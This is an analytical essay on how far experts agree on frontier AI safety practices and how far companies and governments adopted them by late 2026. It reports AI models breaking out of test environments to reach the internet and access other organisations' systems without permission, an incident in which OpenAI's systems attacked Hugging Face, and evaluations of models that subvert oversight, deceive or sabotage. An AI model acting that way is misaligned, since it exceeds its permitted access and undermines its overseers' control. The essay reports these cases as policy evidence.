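Uuk and colleagues changed the wording of their incident-reporting measure before the 2024 survey, which affects what the results show about sharing between labs. In their earlier list, reports would go to governments and "other providers". In the final version, companies would share them with "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments". Competitors might still count as appropriate stakeholders, but respondents no longer had to consider whether a company should tell competitors about its failures. The reworded measure received the highest ratings in the survey.

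Two of the five lists recommend licensing and the other three don't cover it, so the table can't show that experts oppose it. The evidence on sharing between labs is stronger, because all five lists could have recommended it.

Safety cases would be a natural thirteenth row, since they are central to the *Science* paper. Uuk and colleagues asked about "sharing safety cases", but their published table describes this as telling a regulator how a company makes high-stakes decisions, and it gives the same description for a different measure, on transparent governance. The repetition may be a mistake, but it leaves unclear what the respondents rated.

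### What counts as an audit?

The table has five identical entries for outside audits. These entries don't show whether a company would meet the lists' recommendations by hiring a consultancy for a week before releasing a model, agreeing on the tests with it in advance, and giving it only the access that any customer has.

It has met the 2023 recommendation that labs should "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". Schuett and colleagues didn't define the term further.

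It has not met the 2024 version, in which Uuk and colleagues described an outside assessment that contributes to a judgement about whether the model is safe. The auditors, who could be from a government, would be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on data of their choice) or have other suitable technical access. Muehlhauser wants the law to require some evaluation by an independent auditor "meeting certain criteria", but he doesn't give the criteria, so we can't tell whether it has met his version.

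The company is furthest from meeting the version in the *Science* paper, which calls for regulators to require on-site access to a model's internals from the start of development. Agreeing on the tests in advance would also defeat the purpose of the double-blind audits that Bengio and colleagues hope for in the Singapore Consensus.

All five lists support having outsiders examine powerful models, so five recommendations is still a fair count, but they agree on no more than that. The 2023 survey and Muehlhauser's list do not clearly call for giving auditors more access than a customer gets. Only the *Science* paper and Muehlhauser's list call for audits required by law, although the 2024 respondents were told to assume a legal requirement when they rated the measure.

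The five descriptions of an audit also leave out what happens when a model fails one. One attendee at Uuk and colleagues' June 2024 workshop thought audits would be powerful only if somebody defined acceptable risk and "models that fail will be prevented from deployment". The *Science* paper does ask for risk assessments in general to have enforceable consequences.

### Does support fall with detail, cost or distrust?

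The three practices with full support all gather information, and none of them stops a company from doing anything until somebody acts on the results. But experts don't always agree on gathering information or disagree on using it. In the table, pausing did well in both surveys, although it would be a drastic use of information, and registering a training run with a government did badly in 2024, although it only provides information.

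Support may fall as items become more specific. The 2023 survey allows a rough test because it has general and specific items on the same subject. For example, 98% of respondents agreed that labs should place "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models, 92% that labs should release models in stages, 84% that they should not open-source them unless that is safe enough, and 76% that they should strongly consider offering them only through an API. Schuett and colleagues suspect that support was lower for particular release strategies because the right one depends on the circumstances.

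Agreement on information security declines similarly, but partly for a different reason. It was 97% for "adequate measures" against espionage, 88% for security that eventually matches that of intelligence agencies, and 78% for complying with security standards, of which the item named two examples. Excluding "I don't know" answers, the figures are 97%, 90% and 91%, so most of the drop for standards came from those answers rather than from objections.

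Some specific practices also did well, including hiring outside red teams and "dual control", which requires at least two people to approve critical decisions about a model. Of 38 people, 84% agreed with dual control and one opposed it. Yet the conference attendees in 2024 put it among the five *least* effective of 37 measures, and one of them pointed out that it fails if nobody has vetted the two people properly. People can agree with a practice because it is a sensible precaution, even if few of them expect much from it.

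Cost to companies is a worse guide to which practices experts support. Matching the security of an intelligence agency, assigning a significant fraction of staff to safety and pausing development would all be very expensive, yet 88% to 96% of respondents supported each one. Telling other labs about an upcoming release would cost almost nothing, apart from any commercial disadvantage, but only 42% supported it.

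Respondents didn't have to pay for the practices they endorsed, though lab staff's employers would. Lab staff supported top-level security (a mean of 1.28 against 1.59) and internal audit teams (1.12 against 1.55) less strongly than academics and civil society did. But they gave stronger support to board risk committees (1.61 against 1.08) and publishing risk assessments (1.65 against 1.17). None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 12 people from outside the labs answered each of the last two items. The results don't suggest that lab staff consistently rejected practices that would burden their employers.

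The third possibility is that support falls when a practice requires trust in a government or a rival. Six of the 50 items in 2023 would have labs give information or access to one or the other:

| Item | M |
|---|---|
| Report safety incidents to governments and other labs | 1.72 |
| Share security information with other labs | 1.49 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 1.06 |
| Notify a government before release | 0.90 |
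| Let other labs' researchers examine models before release | 0.72 |
| Notify other labs before release | 0.44 |

The six items average 1.06, compared with 1.44 for the other 44, so distrust seems to have some effect. But the top two of the six scored very well, even though they involve the same governments and competitors as the rest. Those two are mainly about accidents, attacks and threats. The other four are about a company's plans or its unreleased models, and they average only 0.78.

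The timing probably matters because outsiders who learn about a model before its release have more influence over what the company does next. A government may try to delay the release, and a rival may bring forward a competing product. An incident report can be embarrassing, but it gives outsiders much less influence. This explanation fits the data better than specificity or cost does, but it was formed after the fact and is based on four items.

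Academics in the 2023 survey also supported registration much more than lab staff did, and the *Science* paper recommends that governments be ready to license frontier systems as well as register them. These experts may favor such measures mainly because they would give a government the power to delay a release.

### How separate are the five lists?

If five unconnected groups had each recommended outside audits, the agreement between them would be impressive. But these groups were closely connected:

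- Seven of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had co-written the *Science* paper: Bengio, Russell, Song, Xue, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Tegan Maharaj. Sören Mindermann, another co-author, was a lead writer in Singapore.
- Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both surveys, and Jonas Schuett, who led the 2023 survey, reviewed the paper on the 2024 one.
- Muehlhauser answered the 2023 survey. So did Russell and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, and Chris Meserole, who later joined the Singapore committee.
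- Anthony Barrett, Iason Gabriel and Hannah Rose Kirk answered both surveys.
- Six people who answered the 2024 survey contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, including Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers.
- The Future of Life Institute employed three of the six authors of the 2024 survey. Its staff also helped to write and organise the Singapore Consensus.

These are minimum counts, because 18 respondents to the 2023 survey and 19 to the 2024 survey didn't agree to have their names published.

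The smaller surveys are connected to the same group. The named respondents in 2024 include Atte Ojanen, who led the European policy Delphi; Joe O'Brien, who led the survey on research topics; and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who helped run the Unjournal's evaluation of the 2023 survey.

The items overlap too. More than half of the measures in the 2024 survey came at least partly from the 2023 survey, which is the only source Uuk and colleagues cite for registration of training runs. They also cite it for whistleblower protection, which one respondent had suggested adding to the 2023 survey's 50 items.

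Some respondents also rated ideas from their own work. Barrett, O'Brien and Ben Bucknall all answered the 2024 survey, and Uuk and colleagues cite papers by each of them as sources for the measures. Three people out of 76 couldn't have changed the results much. Still, the overlap shows that in such a small field, researchers often ask the people who propose practices to judge them.

Agreement among lists is weaker evidence that a practice is good when the lists copy one another. Suppose that a list recommends a good practice 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, and that you initially think a practice is equally likely to be good or poor. If one list recommends it, the odds that it is good are multiplied by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which raises the probability from 50% to 64%. If five independent lists recommend it, the odds become 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.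 But if four of those lists copied the first, the probability stays at 64% because the copies add no evidence.

The real lists are somewhere in between. Nobody knows exactly where, because that depends on how often the same people would have made the same mistake. The *Science* paper and the Singapore Consensus seem the least independent pair, since half of the Singapore committee had already signed the paper. The two surveys are more independent. They share only three named respondents, and respondents to the later survey could give low ratings to items from the earlier one, as they did with registration.

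Shared items across lists cause a different problem from shared people. The 2024 respondents were mostly new, so their support for audits is additional evidence that experts like audits. But most of their options came from earlier lists and proposals, so the survey is much weaker evidence that audits are better than practices missing from the survey.

### From "very little consensus" to 85% agreement

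Muehlhauser found "very little consensus" on goals in 2021, but average agreement with the practices in the 2023 survey was 85%. It is unclear whether experts changed their minds that quickly.

The dates explain some of the difference. By 2023, labs had begun to carry out or announce several of the practices, so people had concrete examples to agree with. In April 2023, Muehlhauser wrote that "much has changed" since his earlier doubts.

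But about a week before the survey opened, he also wrote that "many experts oppose (or support) each one" of those ideas. His list included independent evaluation, incident reporting, better security and more safety research, and survey respondents strongly supported versions of all four. Experts can't have gone from division to near-unanimity in a week, so something else must explain the difference.

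The people asked were partly different. In 2021 Muehlhauser talked to longtermist veterans, whereas about half of the 2023 survey's respondents worked at AGI labs. He doesn't say which experts he meant in April 2023, but they may have included people who doubted that AI posed an extreme risk, and the survey invited few of those. The groups overlapped, since Muehlhauser and his colleague Holden Karnofsky both answered the survey.

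Most of the difference probably comes from the questions each source addressed. In 2021 Muehlhauser asked whether achieving a goal would make the long-run future better, after allowing for every side effect. In April 2023 he discussed what the US government should require or fund. Schuett and colleagues asked only whether labs should follow each practice, and didn't mention drawbacks.

One person could easily count as a supporter of audits in the survey and still add to the disagreement in Muehlhauser's conversations. She might strongly agree that labs should commission audits, because a careful company would do so, but oppose a law that requires them, because she expects the government to write it badly. She might also have no idea whether such a law would reduce the risk of catastrophe, because it could help a less careful company in another country take the lead.

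Later evidence also suggests that agreement among experts depends more on the question they are asked than on the date. Respondents to the thresholds survey in late 2024 split over how thresholds should work. If experts had simply come to agree over time, that survey should have found at least as much agreement as the 2023 one did. Muehlhauser offered his ideas without waiting for experts to agree. He thought that the US generally over-regulates, but that ambitious regulation was justified when half of the experts on a technology saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome.

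## Have companies and governments adopted the practices with the most support?

By December 2026, companies or governments had adopted each of the best-supported practices, though usually in a weaker form than recommended. Outside audits, which nearly every expert backed in 2023, still depend mainly on voluntary agreements. Notifying governments had much less support but has been adopted to about the same extent, largely because governments wanted it.

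Most of what companies must do, or have promised to do, comes from four documents:

- **The EU code of practice.** It came out in July 2025 and explains how companies can meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing is optional. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.
- **California's SB 53.** This law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.
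- **New York's RAISE Act.** The governor signed it in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027. It largely follows the Californian law.
- **The White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed this two-page agreement on 29 September 2026. It creates no new legal duties, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although President Trump told reporters it was morally binding.

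| Practice | What the law requires | What companies have promised | What they have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | California: disclose how far outsiders took part in testing | EU code: use outside evaluators, with exceptions. Accord: hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Evaluators work inside Anthropic and have agreements with OpenAI |
| Risk assessments and dangerous capability evaluations | EU: assess systemic risks. California: publish a safety framework and summaries of assessments | Accord: monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Routine at the leading companies |
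| Incident reporting | EU and California now, New York from 2027 | EU code: report within set deadlines | Some public disclosures; reports to officials are mostly confidential |
| Board-level risk governance | California: describe internal governance | EU code: assign oversight of risk. Accord: give a board committee oversight | OpenAI has a board safety committee; evidence on others is patchy |
| Notice to governments | EU: notify the Commission of models above a compute threshold | US: a voluntary framework for access before release | US and UK government bodies have tested some models before release |

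### Outside audits

Outsiders were testing some models years before the Accord. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in March 2023. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute questionnaire (2025), it named several groups that tested its o3 model, including Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, such tests often covered only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

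After details of that attack came out, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

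Those redactions mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and why, so readers know the report is incomplete, but they must take its conclusions largely on trust.

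An earlier METR exercise involved less redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains part of the difference, since competitors would very much like to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. If so, the public may see the least on the topics where outside access is most valuable.

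OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors:

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
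| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and any request for further access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied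 that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on publication also vary by assessor. According to Apollo's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain these conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement.

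Transluce accepted a stricter limit. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. If Apollo is right, Transluce's public report will leave out the stage where an outside view is most needed. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. That helps, but the public can't check what the committee does with them.

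The Accord extends outside audits to companies that have said less about such audits. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the six companies have agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for those controls, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

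The order of the dates is a little odd, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would check. That leaves time to plan the audit, but the company still writes its own standards. The dated commitments also don't specify how much access an auditor gets or what happens if a model fails. A company could meet the December deadline with a one-week consultancy contract, which would satisfy the 2023 survey item but few of the later ones.

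Legislators have been more cautious. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 only requires companies to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments. The EU code goes further and calls for outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, except when a company shows that a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

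### Risk assessments and dangerous capability evaluations

Of the listed practices, risk assessment has come closest to following the path Schuett and colleagues expected, from company practice to standards to law. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each describes dangerous capabilities to test for and what the company will do if it finds them. Also in May 2024, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

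California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Companies that sign the EU code of practice normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the European market.

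Under both sets of rules, however, companies mostly choose their own risk thresholds. In California, officials can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a lenient one. Respondents to the 2024 thresholds survey firmly rejected leaving the choice of thresholds to companies alone.

An assessment can also satisfy these rules and still rest on thin evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had saturated, meaning that the model scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be very informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. This is a reasonable fallback, but it falls short of the "extensive measures" that experts endorsed in 2023.

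Outside checks can also come later than recommended. The 2023 item on audits recommended one before release, but METR (2026) finished reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 after the model was released. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak and wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

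### Incident reporting

Among the popular practices, incident reporting now has the clearest legal force, with deadlines in three jurisdictions. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline will be 72 hours. The EU code allows between two and 15 days for an initial report, depending on the harm.

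SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly than the 2023 survey item, which refers to "accidents and near misses". It covers the theft of a model or loss of control over it only when someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A near miss would often not meet this definition.

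In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, as Mascellino reports. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents that year. If nobody is hurt, such a case doesn't clearly meet the Californian definition, even though other developers could learn from it. Under the 2023 item, labs would also report incidents to each other, which none of these laws requires.

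Outsiders can't count the reports companies have filed, because California exempts those reports from public-records requests and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, and Muehlhauser's 2023 list of policy ideas allowed for it. But if few incidents become public, outsiders can't tell whether few happened, few met the definition, or few companies complied.

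### Board-level risk governance

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues recommended a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. The EU code mentions these three arrangements, or close equivalents, as examples of how a company could assign responsibility for systemic risk. The Accord similarly calls for an internal team that checks the controls and an independent board committee that hears from both the internal and external auditors.

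OpenAI discloses the most recognisable version of a board safety committee. Its Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it. It is harder to tell how much the boards of the other companies consider the dangers of particular models. Stock exchanges already require listed companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia to have an audit committee, but those committees exist mainly to oversee financial reporting. A company might meet the Accord by adding AI safety to the agenda of a committee it already has.

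The deadline is also the least firm of the five on the White House's list. Stan reports that companies only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. Boards don't publish their minutes, so outsiders may learn that a committee met but not whether it changed anything.

SB 53 requires large developers to publicly describe the internal governance that makes sure they follow their frameworks, but it doesn't require a particular committee or officer. That is less than the experts asked for, though employees and journalists can compare the description with what they see.

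### How do companies compare?

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) got a D or lower.

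The experts worked from public documents and companies' answers to questionnaires. The answers can reveal details such as those OpenAI gave in the summer of 2025 about who had tested o3. But neither source lets the experts inspect a company's internal practice, so the grades measure disclosure as well as adoption, and a company that does careful work in private can look the same as one that does nothing.

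A single letter grade also combines things that the consensus lists keep separate. The Index counts both how models behave on tests of present-day harms and whether a company has a convincing plan for controlling much more capable AI, so a poor grade doesn't mean that a company has skipped audits or risk assessments. The Institute campaigns for much stricter limits on advanced AI, which may affect what it chooses to measure, although the graders are independent. The grades predate the Accord and the embedded assessors. They are evidence of a wide gap between the top three companies and the rest at the end of 2025, but they don't measure any one practice.

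### Notice to governments

Notifying governments before releasing a model was one of the least popular practices in the 2023 survey, but governments began to adopt it almost at once. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the US government about their training runs and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

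AI companies continued to give governments voluntary access to their models after the change. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine major new models before and after release, and in 2025 OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes among o3's testers. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of the company learning that it will.

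In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

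The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't tell what officials test for or what would lead them to ask for a delay. It is also unclear how well prepared the testers are. In spring 2026, Transformer published an article titled *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

Giving governments early notice of new models had only lukewarm support, but it probably got this far because governments benefit from it and can use powers such as export controls to insist on it. As AI became more useful for cyberattacks, officials had an obvious interest in seeing a new model before criminals and foreign governments did. Rival labs would also like notice of each other's releases, but they have no such powers. Notifying other labs scored lowest of all the items in 2023, and no comparable duty to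 do so has appeared.

The survey could hardly have picked this up, because its respondents included many lab staff but nobody who gave government as their sector. It measured what specialists thought labs *should* do, mostly from the point of view of those who would give the notice rather than receive it. It wasn't meant to predict adoption and does so poorly here.

A list of practices that experts support can still give companies and governments a measure to adopt when they come under pressure, but it doesn't create that pressure. When the public became alarmed in September 2026, companies offered outside evaluation, which experts had been recommending for years, and the White House asked for it too. Nearly all the experts had backed audits in May 2023, but three years of agreement hadn't produced anything like the access that companies offered within weeks of a serious incident.

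Whistleblower protection fits the same pattern. It wasn't on the 2023 list, yet SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Five or six practices are too few to properly test whether support predicts adoption, and each has had several versions. Still, this record suggests that what officials want and what companies can accept are better guides to what governments will adopt next than the mean scores are.

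### Did the lists influence the rules?

None of the four documents appears to name any of the consensus lists as its source. SB 53's opening findings credit a different expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which wrote a report at the governor's request. The Accord presents its measures as commitments by the companies, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

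Influence through people is easier to trace. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU code, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 survey, was vice-chair of the group on companies' internal risk governance. That could be why the code's examples include the survey team's three recommendations for company boards. These links are far from proof, because anyone drafting such a code would have known about risk committees, chief risk officers and internal auditors, which banks and insurers had used for decades.
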